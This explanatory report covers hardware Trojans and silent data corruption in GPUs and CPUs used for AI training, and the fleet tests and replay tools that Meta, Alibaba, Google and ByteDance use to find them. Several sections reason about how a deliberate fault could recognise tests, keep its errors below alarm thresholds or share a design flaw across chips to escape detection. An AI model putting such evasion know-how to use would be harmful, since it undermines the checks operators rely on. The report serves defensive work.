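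Operators cannot use any of these methods in fleet testing. Imaging would destroy the machines they want to keep. Design analysis requires the netlist, which companies that buy their GPUs do not normally have. Google designs its own accelerators and could check their netlists, but it should do that before manufacture. Comparing power consumption requires a chip already shown by other means to be clean. Fleet tests check only a chip's answers, which is practical on every machine but cannot activate Trojans with long triggers.

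### Designing a fault before the software exists

The saboteur also has a serious problem, because a GPU's circuits are final before the first chip is sold, and operators then use the chip for years with software written after its design was finished. The makers of fast16 could study the programs they attacked, but the designer of a Trojan for AI training would have to guess which number formats, instructions and values future training runs will use. The slides for Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues' 2013 talk, *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, suggest that even without this problem, an attacker's main practical obstacle is probably learning the chip's design and test procedure.

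A rare trigger is also hard for the saboteur to activate. A multiplier that would receive a particular 64-bit value once in 585 years of random tests would be just as unlikely to receive it by chance during training. The saboteur therefore needs a condition that is much more common in training than in tests, or a way to produce it on demand. Becker and colleagues mention an earlier processor Trojan that gave an attacker control of the machine when it received a particular network message. Producing a chosen value at a multiplier during training would be harder, because the numbers that reach it depend on the model's weights, which change at every step. Even someone who had written part of the training text could not easily predict those numbers.

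A trigger that does not depend on the data avoids this difficulty. Heidary and Joardar (2026), in *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, simulated a change to multipliers that makes some of their transistors wear out faster. The multipliers give correct answers when new, so they should pass manufacturing tests, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the AI model. After four simulated years, accuracy had fallen by 51% on average for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and by 14% for transformers, which most chatbots use. These figures are for running finished models, not for training them.

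Fleet testing is better suited to such a fault than factory testing. A worn multiplier makes mistakes in ordinary arithmetic, so an operator who keeps testing machines as they age would have a good chance of noticing the fault. An operator might also replace the chips before the damage became serious. In general, the less a trigger depends on particular software, the more likely it is to activate during a test.

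FINN-Tro got around the problem in another way. FINN generates the circuit after the neural network exists, so the attackers knew which part of the circuit would produce the network's answers and could place the Trojan there. This is possible with a reconfigurable chip, but a GPU's circuit can't be changed after manufacture.

A GPU's supplier can change the chip's firmware at any time, which weakens the argument that a Trojan's designer cannot know what software the chip will run in the future. On many chips, firmware controls the voltage and clock speed, and a bad setting for either can cause errors. A malicious update could also activate or adjust a Trojan already in the circuit, so the designer would not have to choose the exact trigger years in advance. But firmware cannot add circuits. Without a Trojan, it can cause only the errors that the existing hardware allows, and errors from a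 low voltage would be hard to confine to particular calculations or to keep small.

The attacker would also need access to the updates years after the chip was made, which a saboteur at the foundry may not have. A malicious chip vendor, or someone who has broken into the vendor's update system, could get that access much more easily. But operators also have more ways to investigate in this case. They can compare firmware files between machines, go back to an earlier version, and run the same tests before and after an update. If the wrong answers begin with the update, the firmware is a likely cause.

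## Meta's tests across its fleet

Meta tests machines for silent data corruption when it updates their firmware, among other occasions. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) describes the company's two testing tools, Fleetscanner and Ripple. Meta has since added Hardware Sentinel, which looks for faulty chips by examining the errors that ordinary programs cause, without running tests.

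Operators used to stop testing once a machine entered service. The manufacturer had tested the chip for a few hours, the firm that assembled the racks had tested it for a few days, and the operator ran a last check on arrival. Meta found these tests insufficient, partly because chips change with age. In one experiment, its engineers ran the same calculations on one device every day, and the results were correct for six months before the device began to fail.

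### Fleetscanner and Ripple

Fleetscanner uses the time when a machine is out of service anyway:

1. Meta moves the live work to other machines, because this one needs a repair, a new installation, or an upgrade of its firmware or operating system.
2. Fleetscanner picks tests that suit the type of machine and the time available.
3. The machine performs calculations with known answers, and Fleetscanner compares the results.
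4. A machine that passes goes back to live work. One that fails goes to a quarantine pool, where engineers investigate it and use what they learn to improve the tests.

The tests come from chip vendors and from Meta's experience with faulty machines. They can run for minutes and load the chip heavily because the machine is not running live work.

Ripple runs beside live work, for a few hundred milliseconds at most. Engineers cut down Fleetscanner's tests for it, which loses some coverage. Before using Ripple with a new kind of work, they measure how much it slows that work and set a limit. After that it is always on, and only its intensity changes. Meta can therefore get a new test to the whole fleet within a couple of weeks, without waiting for each machine's next maintenance. Ripple also makes the chip switch often between tests and live work, which exposes some faults that a long, steady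 test misses.

The 2022 figures show how differently the two tools spend their time. The averages per test follow from the totals.

| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | about 68 million in total | about 2.5 billion a month |
| Testing time | about 4 billion seconds in total | about 100 million seconds a month |
| Average length of a test | 59 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| Coverage | 93% | 77% |
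| Time to find the 70% of faults that both tools found | about 6 months | about 15 days |

Ripple's speed probably comes more from how often it tests each machine than from the quality of its tests. In a blog post that accompanied the paper, Meta (2022) reported that Fleetscanner tested each machine every 180 days on average. By 2025, according to Meta, Fleetscanner covered the entire fleet every 45 to 60 days and Ripple did so in days.

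Both tools compare results with exact answers, so making a fault's errors smaller does not help hide it. A product that is wrong in the last digit fails the test just as a product of zero does. Monitoring the loss, by contrast, can miss small errors because they are lost in the noise. The known answers also help detect a fault that many machines share, provided the answers were computed on hardware without that fault.

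### Hardware Sentinel

When a program attempts something illegal, such as reading memory that does not belong to it, the processor interrupts it and raises an exception, which the operating system's kernel handles. Hardware Sentinel searches these exceptions for anomalies tied to particular processor cores. A software bug would normally crash a program on any core, so if a machine with 64 cores has had 20 crashes, 15 of them on the same core, that core is more likely to be at fault than the program.

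Meta reports that Hardware Sentinel outperforms testing-based methods by 41% across chip designs, applications and data centres. Meta does not define this figure in its post or say how many machines it is based on, but it probably means that Hardware Sentinel finds 41% more faulty machines.

Hardware Sentinel has an advantage against deliberate faults because it analyses ordinary work, so it can catch a fault that stays inactive during tests. But it can only catch faults that cause exceptions, and a gradient that is half a per cent too large will not cause one. A fault in the chip's design would also probably be in every core, so no single core would stand out.

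### What the coverage figures count

The 93% and 77% in the table are narrower than they look. Dixit and colleagues calculated them for a large subset of the defects in one family of CPU defects, and they say that the figures vary with the type of defect. The whole, the 100%, is the set of faults that at least one of the two tools found. Both tools found 70% of the set, Fleetscanner alone found 23%, and Ripple alone found 7%. Together they have a coverage of 100% by definition, and the figures say nothing about faults that neither tool found. (Meta's blog post says that only Fleetscanner can find the last 30%. This is probably a slip, since the post's own table credits Ripple with 7 of those 30 points.)

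Biologists who count animals have a way to estimate how many they never saw. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Applied to Meta's figures, and assuming that the two tools find faults independently, the number that both missed for every 100 found would be

$$\frac{\text{found by Fleetscanner only} \times \text{found by Ripple only}}{\text{found by both}} = \frac{23 \times 7}{70} = 2.3$$

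This estimate is almost certainly too low. Ripple's tests are adapted from Fleetscanner's, so a fault that escapes one tool is more likely than average to escape the other. The estimate is no use for a fault that someone designed to pass both tools' tests.

Coverage can also fall without any change in the tests, when a new method finds faults that they missed. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of more than 3,000 Google servers that were either suspected or confirmed to be defective. The checks built into Google's open-source test programs found 64 faulty servers. The researchers then added a different kind of check, mostly to the same programs and the software libraries they use, and found 31 more, so the coverage of the built-in checks was 67% (64 of 95). Adding the new checks to programs that imitate ordinary data-centre work exposed another 11 faulty servers,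 which lowered that coverage to 60%. Six other servers passed all of these checks, although they had already failed some other test.

Operators would like to know how much of a chip's possible behaviour their tests exercise. According to Vavelidou and colleagues, no known metric measures this accurately for real defects, so operators instead report the faults they have found.

### What repeated testing found at Alibaba

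*Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports on 32 months of tests that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, ran independently of Meta on more than a million processors in its cloud. The company tested them at three points before they entered service and every three months afterwards.

| When the test took place | Faulty processors per 10,000 |
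|---|---|
| After delivery from the factory | 0.776 |
| After delivery to the data centre | 0.180 |
| After installation of the operating system | 2.306 |
| Every three months in service | 0.348 |
| Total | 3.61 |

Tests before service caught about 90% of the faulty processors. The other 10% passed all of those tests, and some also passed several rounds of regular tests. Some may have developed the fault with age, and others may have had it all along. The overall fault rate is about a third of the one in a thousand that Meta reports, but the two companies used different tests on different chips, so the comparison is weak evidence about whose chips are better.

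Wang and colleagues also found processors that passed all 633 tests in the suite but caused errors in Alibaba's services. These faults appeared only when several threads of a program competed in complicated ways.

A processor that fails a test may fail it only rarely. Some combinations of processor and test produced hundreds of errors a minute, while others produced one error in 100 minutes. A one-minute test would catch a fault with the lower error rate about 1% of the time.

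Heat explains some of this. One processor failed a certain test only above 59 °C, though it idled at about 45 °C, and days of testing below 59 °C produced no errors. Another failed a test only after a more demanding test had warmed it up. An update made the test software more efficient, so it produced less heat and some errors on a faulty processor became less frequent. A machine also cools down after it stops live work, unless the tests keep it warm. A natural fault can therefore cause errors in ordinary work but not during a test.

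Wang and colleagues propose concentrating on tests that have found faults before. In one part of the fleet, with tens of thousands of processors, 560 of the 633 tests had never found a fault. Their system, Farron, cut a round of testing from 10.55 hours to 1.02 and still found a larger share of the known errors on the six processors they tried. This suits natural faults, which tend to recur in the same parts of the same chip models, but it would also help a saboteur, because tests chosen by past success are easier to predict.

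### Faults that are active only some of the time

If Fleetscanner tests each machine every 45 to 60 days, a natural fault that starts at a random time will continue for an average of three or four weeks before the next test. At the 2022 average interval of 180 days, it would have continued for an average of three months.

If maintenance continued as usual during a 54-day training run like Llama 3's, and Fleetscanner tested each machine every 60 days, 90% of the machines would be tested once during the run and 10% would not be tested at all. With a test every 45 days, all of the machines would be tested at least once and 20% would be tested twice. A fault could therefore corrupt most of a run and still go undetected if it didn't appear during the few minutes of testing.

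Random testing makes this much harder, as long as the fault cannot tell when a test is running. Suppose the fault is active for a fraction $a$ of the time, each test catches it if it is active, and the tests fall at independent random moments. The chance that it escapes all of $n$ tests is

$$P = (1-a)^n$$

| Share of time the fault is active | Escapes 100 tests | Escapes 500 tests | Escapes 1,000 tests |
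|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Ripple runs enough tests for such numbers to be realistic. Meta says only that it has millions of machines. If it had 2.5 million, each would get about 1,000 Ripple tests a month, taking 40 seconds in total. A fault that was active 1% of the time would then have about a one in 23,000 chance of going undetected for the month. But not every test uses the faulty part of the chip. If only one in 50 does, the machine gets 20 useful tests a month, and the fault has an 82% chance of going undetected for a month and a 9% chance of going undetected for a year.

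For a fault that is active in only one stretch of time, an operator should prefer many short tests spread over time to one long session. Suppose the fault is active for 1% of the 54-day run, all within a single 13-hour stretch. A hundred tests in one maintenance session are then hardly better than one test, because they are not independent. The whole session either falls within those 13 hours or does not, and the chance that it does is about 1%. Ripple's 1,000 tests a month would put about 18 tests in the same stretch.

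Repeated testing is also effective against a fault that is dormant at first, as it is against multipliers made to wear out early, because the tests continue after the fault becomes active.

### Faults that recognise a test

This protection depends on the fault being as active in tests as it is in real work. If the two rates, $a_{\text{test}}$ and $a_{\text{work}}$, differ, the chance that the fault escapes $n$ tests is $(1-a_{\text{test}})^n$, which does not depend on $a_{\text{work}}$. If $a_{\text{test}}$ is zero, the fault can corrupt every hour of real work and no number of tests will detect it.

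Maintenance is recognisable because the live work stops, the machine often restarts with new software, and it then performs calculations that it performs at no other time. Firmware could observe all of this, but a circuit inside a multiplier would have much less information. Ripple's tests are harder to distinguish from real work because they run in the middle of it. They are still somewhat predictable because, according to Meta's 2022 post, they follow a predetermined cadence for each service.

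A widespread fault would also have to recognize tests very reliably to escape detection. Suppose a fault misclassifies one test in 1,000 as real work and is active in 1% of those cases, so that it causes one test in 100,000 to fail. A single machine that runs 1,000 tests a month would have a 99% chance of passing them all. If 10,000 machines had the same fault, they would fail about 100 tests a month in total.

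The operator still has to take those failures seriously. In *SiliFuzz*, Serebryany, Lifantsev and colleagues (2021) at Google counted a machine as defective only if they could reproduce the problem on the same core over several days. This is a sensible rule against false alarms, but a core that had failed only once would probably pass the repeat tests, and 100 machines with one failure each could all return to service. An operator would have to keep records of unrepeated failures and check whether they share a chip model or calculation.

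Volkswagen's diesel cars show that a commercial product can behave differently during tests for years. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes software that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a 2015 announcement by California's air regulator, CARB, lists four-cylinder diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015.

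More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed the software. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, regulators uncovered it after researchers at West Virginia University raised questions in 2014 about the cars' emissions in use. The researchers measured the exhaust in ordinary driving and found that the results did not match the laboratory figures, which they could do without knowing how the cars recognised a test.

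The comparison with chips has two weaknesses. A car's emissions test follows a fixed procedure that the manufacturer knows in advance, but an operator's chip tests don't have to. On the other hand, a researcher can measure a car's nitrogen oxides with an instrument, but can only check a chip in ordinary use by repeating at least part of its calculation.

### Making tests less predictable

An operator worried that its tests will be recognized can vary them, randomize their selection and timing, and make them resemble real work. Google's SiliFuzz does the first two and a little of the third. It is based on fuzzing, which tests software with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Google did not have the internal designs of its processors, so Serebryany and colleagues fuzzed programs that imitate a processor or decode its instructions. They kept the inputs that made these programs run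 code they had not run before, reasoning that such inputs would also exercise unusual parts of a real chip. They then added purely random instruction sequences.

The result was a collection of about 500,000 tests, most of them under 100 bytes long and lasting microseconds. Google runs them while machines are in use. Scheduling software picks a testing tool at random, and when it picks SiliFuzz, it reserves four logical cores for up to two minutes. SiliFuzz then runs randomly chosen tests from the collection in random order. Over time, the tests reach every core.

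About 45% of the faulty machines that SiliFuzz found had escaped all of Google's other tools. Some failed almost immediately, and others only after days of testing. One core calculated a cosine as 0.5403023043 instead of 0.5403023059, an error of three parts in a billion. The error appeared after the core had executed certain other instructions, even ones from a different program, and went away by itself some time later. Varied tests hit something like a trigger for this natural fault by chance, but they would have practically no chance of hitting a trigger that required a particular 64-bit value.

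SiliFuzz can also miss a fault in a chip's design. Serebryany and colleagues established the right answer to each candidate test by running it on every type of processor that Google used, and they kept the test only if all types gave the same result. They discarded up to 20% of the candidates for giving more than one result. If every chip of one type had the same deliberate fault, a test that triggered it would have given a different result on that type and been discarded. The rule is reasonable because different types can legitimately behave differently, but an engineer looking for a shared fault should start with the discarded tests.

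The tests do not much resemble real programs either, although Serebryany and colleagues planned to add sequences taken from them. ITHICA, the method that found the extra servers at Google, rebuilds real programs so that many of their instructions run twice, then compares the two results. It does not need a known answer, so almost any program can serve as a test. The method works because subtle natural defects often produce different results as the chip's state changes slightly between the two runs. In 24% of the errors that ITHICA found on a set of closely studied servers, both results were wrong, but in different ways.

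On the servers that both methods tested, ITHICA's version of Google's test programs found 71 faulty servers and SiliFuzz found 42. With a check on every arithmetic instruction, the programs took about 2.2 times as long to run. The programs could resemble live work, but Google ran them as tests on machines it had taken out of service.

Vavelidou and colleagues also disagree with the Alibaba study about what triggers a fault. Wang and colleagues found that tests which failed used the defective instruction far more often than tests which passed. In the Google study, 13 of 22 faulty servers failed a test other than the one that used the defective instruction most, and Vavelidou and colleagues conclude that the instructions executed just before it matter more. Their evidence is good because they could see which instruction had failed, while Wang and colleagues often had to infer it. It doesn't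 show that frequency is irrelevant, since the other nine servers did fail the test that used the instruction most, and it doesn't affect the findings about heat. In either case, a test that repeats one instruction in a loop is a poor substitute for long and varied programs for an operator screening servers.

ITHICA would miss a deliberate fault that gives the same wrong answer both times. Vavelidou and colleagues accept this weakness because the right input exposes a consistent error whatever else the chip is doing, which should make such errors easier to find by other means. This argument is fair for natural defects that fail on many inputs, but it does not hold for a fault that someone tied to one rare input.

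Secrecy is another problem, because random tests are unpredictable only to someone who doesn't know how the operator generates them. Alibaba got its test suite from the chips' manufacturer, which also confirmed every faulty processor in the study. Meta uses vendors' tests alongside its own and shared its early Ripple results with CPU vendors, who then built similar features into their tools. This cooperation is clearly useful for natural faults. But a saboteur who worked for the vendor would know many of the tests in advance and might be the person the operator asks about a suspicious chip. An operator can reduce this risk with little effort by keeping some of its own tests secret.

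A check run on real work is harder to recognise as a test than any separate test. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built Orthrus, which sets aside processor cores to check an application's computations. It detected 87% of the data corruptions the researchers injected when it used one checking core, and 96% when it used four. A checking core with the same design fault could still make the same error and miss the corruption. The case for checking real work is stronger in AI training, because Zheng and colleagues found that the standard synthetic tests missed faults in ByteDance's GPUs.

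## ByteDance's defective GPUs and what found them

ByteDance discovered many of its defective GPUs only because training jobs went wrong. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 of the defective GPUs in detail, of which 13 had interrupted live training and 10 had failed stress tests that used real training workloads. By the time their paper was ready, the company's diagnostic system, SDCHunter, had found 40 defective GPUs in production.

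### How the GPUs failed

The visible failure often occurred at a different point in the program from the original error. In one job, a GPU miscalculated which parts of the model should process which pieces of text. The program crashed slightly later, when two lists that should have matched had different lengths. The line of code where it crashed was correct, so the error message pointed the engineers to the wrong place.

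In another case, engineers ran a job ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in the first two runs, but not in the next two, and then spiked in four of the later runs at different steps from before. A software bug would normally cause a spike at the same step each time, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware and eventually found a defective GPU.

The first wrong results on the 23 GPUs came from nine kinds of operation. Plain matrix multiplication produced the first wrong result on only four of the GPUs (17.3%). This is a problem for the usual stress tests, which mostly multiply large matrices repeatedly.

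Whether a test exposed a defect also depended on the number format. Zheng and colleagues tested four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication in six formats. One failed only in 32-bit floating point and one only in 64-bit. The other two failed in both of these formats, in a shortened 32-bit format, and in 8-bit integers. All four multiplied matrices correctly in bfloat16, the most common training format, so a test that used only bfloat16 would have missed the defects. They presumably caused errors in the parts of training that software keeps at higher precision.

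Some faults also depended on the input values. In 32-bit tests of three GPUs, two gave wrong results across the whole range of inputs, but the third did so only for inputs within certain bands. The third GPU's errors were below 10<sup>-3</sup>, while those on one of the other GPUs ran into the thousands. This fault was accidental, but a hardware Trojan might also act only on particular values and make small errors.

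Zheng and colleagues found no difference between defective and healthy GPUs in hardware error reports, performance counters or status registers. The defective GPUs ran at normal clock speeds and temperatures, and the error counts from their memory's error-correcting codes were unrelated to the wrong results.

Repeating the workload that had flagged a GPU produced a wrong result every time on some GPUs and as rarely as once in 100 million repetitions on others. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a fixed-length stress test is not a reliable way to decide whether to accept a GPU.

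### Old defects or new ones

Tests before deployment found 25% of the faults. Another 25% appeared within the first two months, 10% within six months, and 40% around a year after deployment. Alibaba, by contrast, caught about 90% of its faulty CPUs before they entered service.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the late failures to ageing. According to the vendor's analysis, heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits until they make arithmetic errors. Others put more weight on manufacturing. Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks* reports a common belief that about 80% of silent errors come from chips that left the factory defective. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that too many defective chips escape manufacturing tests.

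The dates alone don't show whether the GPUs became defective with age, because a GPU that was defective from the start, but only on rare inputs, could also run for a year before anyone noticed. Better evidence for ageing is that once a GPU at ByteDance started making errors, it typically made more of them over time. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* also reports that some of the 15 faulty machines it studied passed their cloud provider's checks at first and began to fail them after use in training. Some chips were probably defective from the start, and others probably became defective with age.

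### How SDCHunter works

SDCHunter repeats the training steps that went wrong and compares the results between machines, bit for bit. This is difficult because even healthy GPUs can produce different bits. They normally add numbers in whatever order is fastest, and rounding can make the sum depend on the order. In bfloat16, for example, 256 + 1 rounds to 256 because the format cannot represent 257, so adding 1 twice still gives 256. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258.

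ByteDance therefore fixes the order of the calculations and of the messages between machines. It also makes random choices, such as the order of the training data, repeatable. It does this in ordinary training too, so that a replay matches the original run. These measures changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and reduced debugging time by 70%.

After an alarm, SDCHunter works in two phases:

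1. **Finding the replica.** SDCHunter divides the replicas into two sets and gives both the same training data, starting from the latest checkpoint. Inside each replica, different groups of GPUs handle different layers and pass their results to one another. SDCHunter computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the results at these handovers and compares it with the corresponding hash in the other set. If two sets disagree and there is no majority, a third set on spare machines breaks the tie. Operators then remove the suspect replica and resume training from a verified checkpoint.
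2. **Finding the GPU.** Away from the live job, the suspect replica and a healthy one repeat the problematic step. SDCHunter compares their intermediate results layer by layer. The first difference identifies the faulty operation and the GPU that performed it.

The first phase repeats fewer than 100 steps, and the job resumes within an hour. The second phase also takes less than an hour. Checking everything from the start would be far slower. In one test, hashing every operation's result made a run take almost eight times as long, while hashing only at the handovers added about 4% to the running time. Heavy monitoring can also hide the fault. On two defective GPUs, it reduced the error rate, probably because it changed the timing of the calculations.

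SDCHunter needs an alarm to trigger it, such as a loss spike or an unexplained crash, and at least one healthy set for comparison. It can handle several defective GPUs as long as they do not all produce the same wrong result. If every set has identical corruption, Zheng and colleagues say, consensus cannot resolve it, and operators must fall back on known good machines and the vendor's tests. They consider this unlikely because defective GPUs are rare and independent. That is reasonable for natural faults, but a fault shared across GPUs would violate the assumption, and a "known good" machine of the same model might have it too.

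The fault must also occur again during the replay. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated fleet tests. A fault that corrupts 1% of steps at random has a 63% chance of appearing within 100 steps, but one that corrupts 0.01% has only a 1% chance. The lowest rate in the study is one error in 100 million repetitions, probably of a much smaller piece of work that a single step may contain many times. If the repetitions were whole steps, 100 million of them would be far longer than a normal training run. A fault that depends entirely on the data is easier to reproduce because the replay uses the same data, but the defective GPU must receive the same share of it again.

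A replay must include the defective GPU to reproduce the failure. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in a job on 1,024 machines that disappeared when engineers repeated the job on 512, without the faulty machine. A clean result from a smaller replay is therefore weak evidence that the hardware is healthy.

### What each method found

Zheng and colleagues compared SDCHunter with other methods on real defective GPUs. They also deliberately altered values during training and counted how many of these injected faults some of the methods found.

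| Method | Real defective GPUs found | Injected faults found | Average delay in the injection test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's hardware tools | 30% | not tested | not tested |
| GPU-Burn, a matrix stress test | 20% | not tested | not tested |
| PEPPA-X, which searches for revealing inputs | 37.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Loss and gradient norm | 25% | 16% (loss), 17% (gradient norm) | 127 steps (loss), 109 steps (gradient norm) |
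| Limits on the optimiser's running averages | 50% | 33% | 25 steps |
| Hardware Sentinel's method | 17.5% | not tested | not tested |
| SDCHunter | 100% | 91% | 3 steps |

Hardware Sentinel's method did badly because the GPUs' logs showed abnormal behaviour too late, if at all. Even when the loss and the gradient norm showed that something was wrong, they never identified which GPU was responsible. After more than 100 steps, gradient averaging would long since have spread the error to every replica.

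SDCHunter may have scored 100% by definition, because the real GPUs in the test may be the ones it had already found. All the percentages for real GPUs correspond to whole numbers out of 40, which is also the number of GPUs that SDCHunter had found in production.

The way engineers confirm a defect has a similar effect. They count a GPU as defective if it fails the vendor's tools or if repeated replay reproduces a wrong result. A GPU whose fault never recurred would remain unconfirmed, and one that never caused an alarm would not be investigated, so neither would count as a miss. The comparison still shows how many known defective GPUs the other methods failed to find.

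The injection test is a better measure of what SDCHunter misses, because the researchers knew about every fault. SDCHunter missed 9% of them. One likely reason is that it first checks only the results that pass between groups of GPUs, so an error does not change the hashes if rounding removes it before the next transfer. Comparing all the data found every injected fault, but was far too slow for normal use. The 91% detection rate also depends on which faults the researchers injected, and they did not choose them to evade SDCHunter.

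### Why the vendor's tests score both 70% and 30%

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, report that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool detects 70% of the company's GPUs that have silent data corruption. Later ByteDance papers give much lower detection rates for vendors' tests, but the rates are based on different sets of faulty hardware.

| Paper | Set of faulty hardware | Share found by vendors' tests |
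|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Faulty GPUs in production, with no further description | 70% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Confirmed defective GPUs, apparently 40 | 30% |
| Lei and colleagues | 8 machines that had passed screening but later failed in training | 25% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 21 machines that had passed the vendor's checks but later failed in training | 0% |

The 0% is purely a result of selection, since machines that failed the vendor's checks could not have entered the set. The 25% comes from rerunning the tests on machines that had already passed strict screening, which Lei and colleagues give as the main reason it is below 70%.

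Suppose a vendor's test catches 57 of 100 faulty GPUs before training, and the operator removes those. The operator later runs the test again on the other 43, and it catches 13. The test has found 70% of all the faulty GPUs but only 30% of the ones that reached training, so both figures can be right.

Earlier screening probably explains only part of the 30% that Zheng and colleagues found, because a quarter of their faults appeared before deployment. The remaining difference could come from the mix of defects or from changes to the test. The lower figures are more relevant to an operator deciding whether to trust a GPU that has already passed. They suggest that repeating the same test would find only a minority of the remaining faults.

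### What a deliberate fault would face

If natural faults escape standard tests this often, a fault designed to escape them should do so at least as often. GPU-Burn is publicly available, and someone at the vendor would know the vendor's own tests. The 70% of defective GPUs that those tests missed is not the escape rate for natural faults in general, because many GPUs in the set had already passed some tests. But a saboteur would deliberately select for faults that pass tests, by discarding any design that a known test exposed.

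Bit-for-bit comparison is much harder to evade, because changing even one bit normally changes the hash. The errors from the defective GPU that stayed below 10<sup>-3</sup> would be hard to notice in a loss curve but not in such a comparison. The replay is also real training work, so a fault could not easily detect that it was a test. Even a tiny error should expose the fault if it is confined to one machine and acts again during the replay.

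The weak point is the alarm that prompts someone to run SDCHunter. Loss monitoring detected 16% of the injected faults, so if it had been the only alarm, nobody would have run SDCHunter for the other 84%. A saboteur who kept the errors small could therefore avoid SDCHunter's comparison and would not need to defeat it. In the 23 cases at ByteDance, many alarms came from crashes and other obvious failures, which a careful saboteur would try to prevent.

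Operators could close much of this gap by running the first phase on a schedule, without waiting for an alarm. If a fault acts at random in one step in 1,000, comparing 3,000 steps spread over the run would give a 95% chance of catching it. Half the cluster would duplicate the other half's work during those steps, so the run would lose about 1,500 steps of training. A fault that acted in one step in 100,000 would still have a 97% chance of going undetected, though it would also corrupt far fewer steps.

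Lei and colleagues describe a similar check at ByteDance, where engineers periodically repeat training tasks and check that the losses agree. Zheng and colleagues want to check every step by computing the hashes while the GPUs send each other data. Detecting a fault in one machine would then no longer depend on an alarm, but the method would still be weak against faults that the machines share.

### What happens after a failure

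Software is the more likely cause of most training failures, and ByteDance's procedures reflect this. Wan and colleagues describe ByteRobust, an automated system that responds to failures with a fixed sequence of steps. When a failure has no obvious cause, the system runs diagnostic tests and removes any machine that fails them. If all the machines pass, it treats the problem as temporary and restarts the job. If the job fails again, it undoes recent changes to the code. It uses replay to look for a silently faulty machine only if the job still fails after that.

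This order saves time. In 19 large training jobs, restarting fixed 22.70% of failures and undoing code changes fixed another 9.20%, while only 1.23% required replay. But a fault that occurs rarely may not recur soon after a restart, and the operators would then record the problem as temporary. If the fault doesn't recur soon after the system undoes a code change, ByteRobust wrongly attributes the failure to the new code. Symantec suspects that the engineers whose simulations fast16 corrupted made the same mistake.

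ByteRobust's replay divides the machines into groups in two ways. With 24 machines, numbered from 0, the first division might put machines 12 to 15 together, and the second might put 1, 7, 13 and 19 together. If both groups fail, the faulty machine is 13, the only one they share. The method works well when only one machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is typical. If a common fault made every group fail, engineers would have good reason to blame the software.

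Zhou and colleagues describe a failure at ByteDance in which a single wrong bit sent a piece of text to the wrong part of a model. The job failed about 30 operations later, and engineers took 14 days to find the cause by hand. OpGuard, a tool that compares two runs operation by operation, cut that to about 30 minutes. ByteDance's engineers now use SDCHunter as their first hardware check when the loss spikes.

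A deliberate fault triggered by data could look even more like a software bug than a natural fault does. In the ten runs, the engineers suspected the hardware because the spikes moved around. A fault triggered by a particular value would return at the same step whenever the same GPU received the same data. Replaying the step on another GPU would distinguish the fault from a software bug, because the bug would appear there too. But if every GPU had the fault, the engineers might rewrite the affected code, see the problem disappear, and never learn that the hardware caused it.

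Once SDCHunter has identified a GPU, engineers test it with the vendor's tools and send it for repair if it fails. If it passes, they replay the recorded work until they can reproduce the error in a particular operation. Vendors' tools usually report only that a device is "unhealthy", according to Zhou and colleagues, so the replay often gives more detail about the fault.

Lei and colleagues restarted a GPU that had failed a diagnostic test, and it then passed every offline test. The same fault returned a month later. An operator who trusted the clean results would have put the GPU back into service without monitoring it.

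### What might point to intent

An error pattern that looks designed is poor evidence of sabotage, because natural defects can also produce one. Lei and colleagues examined a matrix in which a single defective execution unit (one of the many small processors inside a GPU) had produced wrong values at regular intervals, mostly in groups of four. Tung and colleagues also found structured errors when they simulated natural defects.

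Similarities between devices are more informative, because natural faults vary so much. Among the 15 faulty machines in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, the average share of wrong values in parts of the model ranged from about 3% to less than one in 100 trillion, and three machines made no errors in that experiment. If several GPUs gave exactly the same wrong answer to the same input, the errors would probably have a common cause. That cause could be an honest design mistake, and Meta did find other machines that failed the same calculation as core 59, but the match would justify a closer look.

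Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping the recorded work that led to an alert, so that engineers can confirm rare faults. An operator could also run it on other GPUs from the same production batch. A deliberate fault shared by the batch should appear on those GPUs whenever they receive the same trigger, while a defect in one chip would not. The correct answer for comparison would have to come from a GPU without the fault, preferably one of a different design, with some allowance for rounding differences.

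Several defective GPUs from the same batch can be suspicious even when their errors differ. Suppose an operator bought its GPUs in 100 batches of equal size and ten of the GPUs are defective. If the defects were independent, the chance that any batch contained three or more of them would be about 1%. Such a cluster would most likely come from a production problem, but *Exploiting Semiconductor Properties for Hardware Trojans* (2009) points out that a process engineer could deliberately make chips from the same wafer wear out early. At ByteDance, where 40% of the faults appeared around a year after deployment, such chips would look like ordinary ageing.

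Errors with a consistent aim would be the strongest sign of a deliberate fault, but also the hardest to recognise. Errors that all go in the same direction are not enough, because a broken circuit can easily make every result too small. It would be more suspicious if faults in several GPUs all affected the same part of a model, or all changed its behaviour in a way that would benefit someone. To notice this, an operator would have to save and compare the wrong values from each incident, whereas for a repair it only needs to know which GPU to remove.

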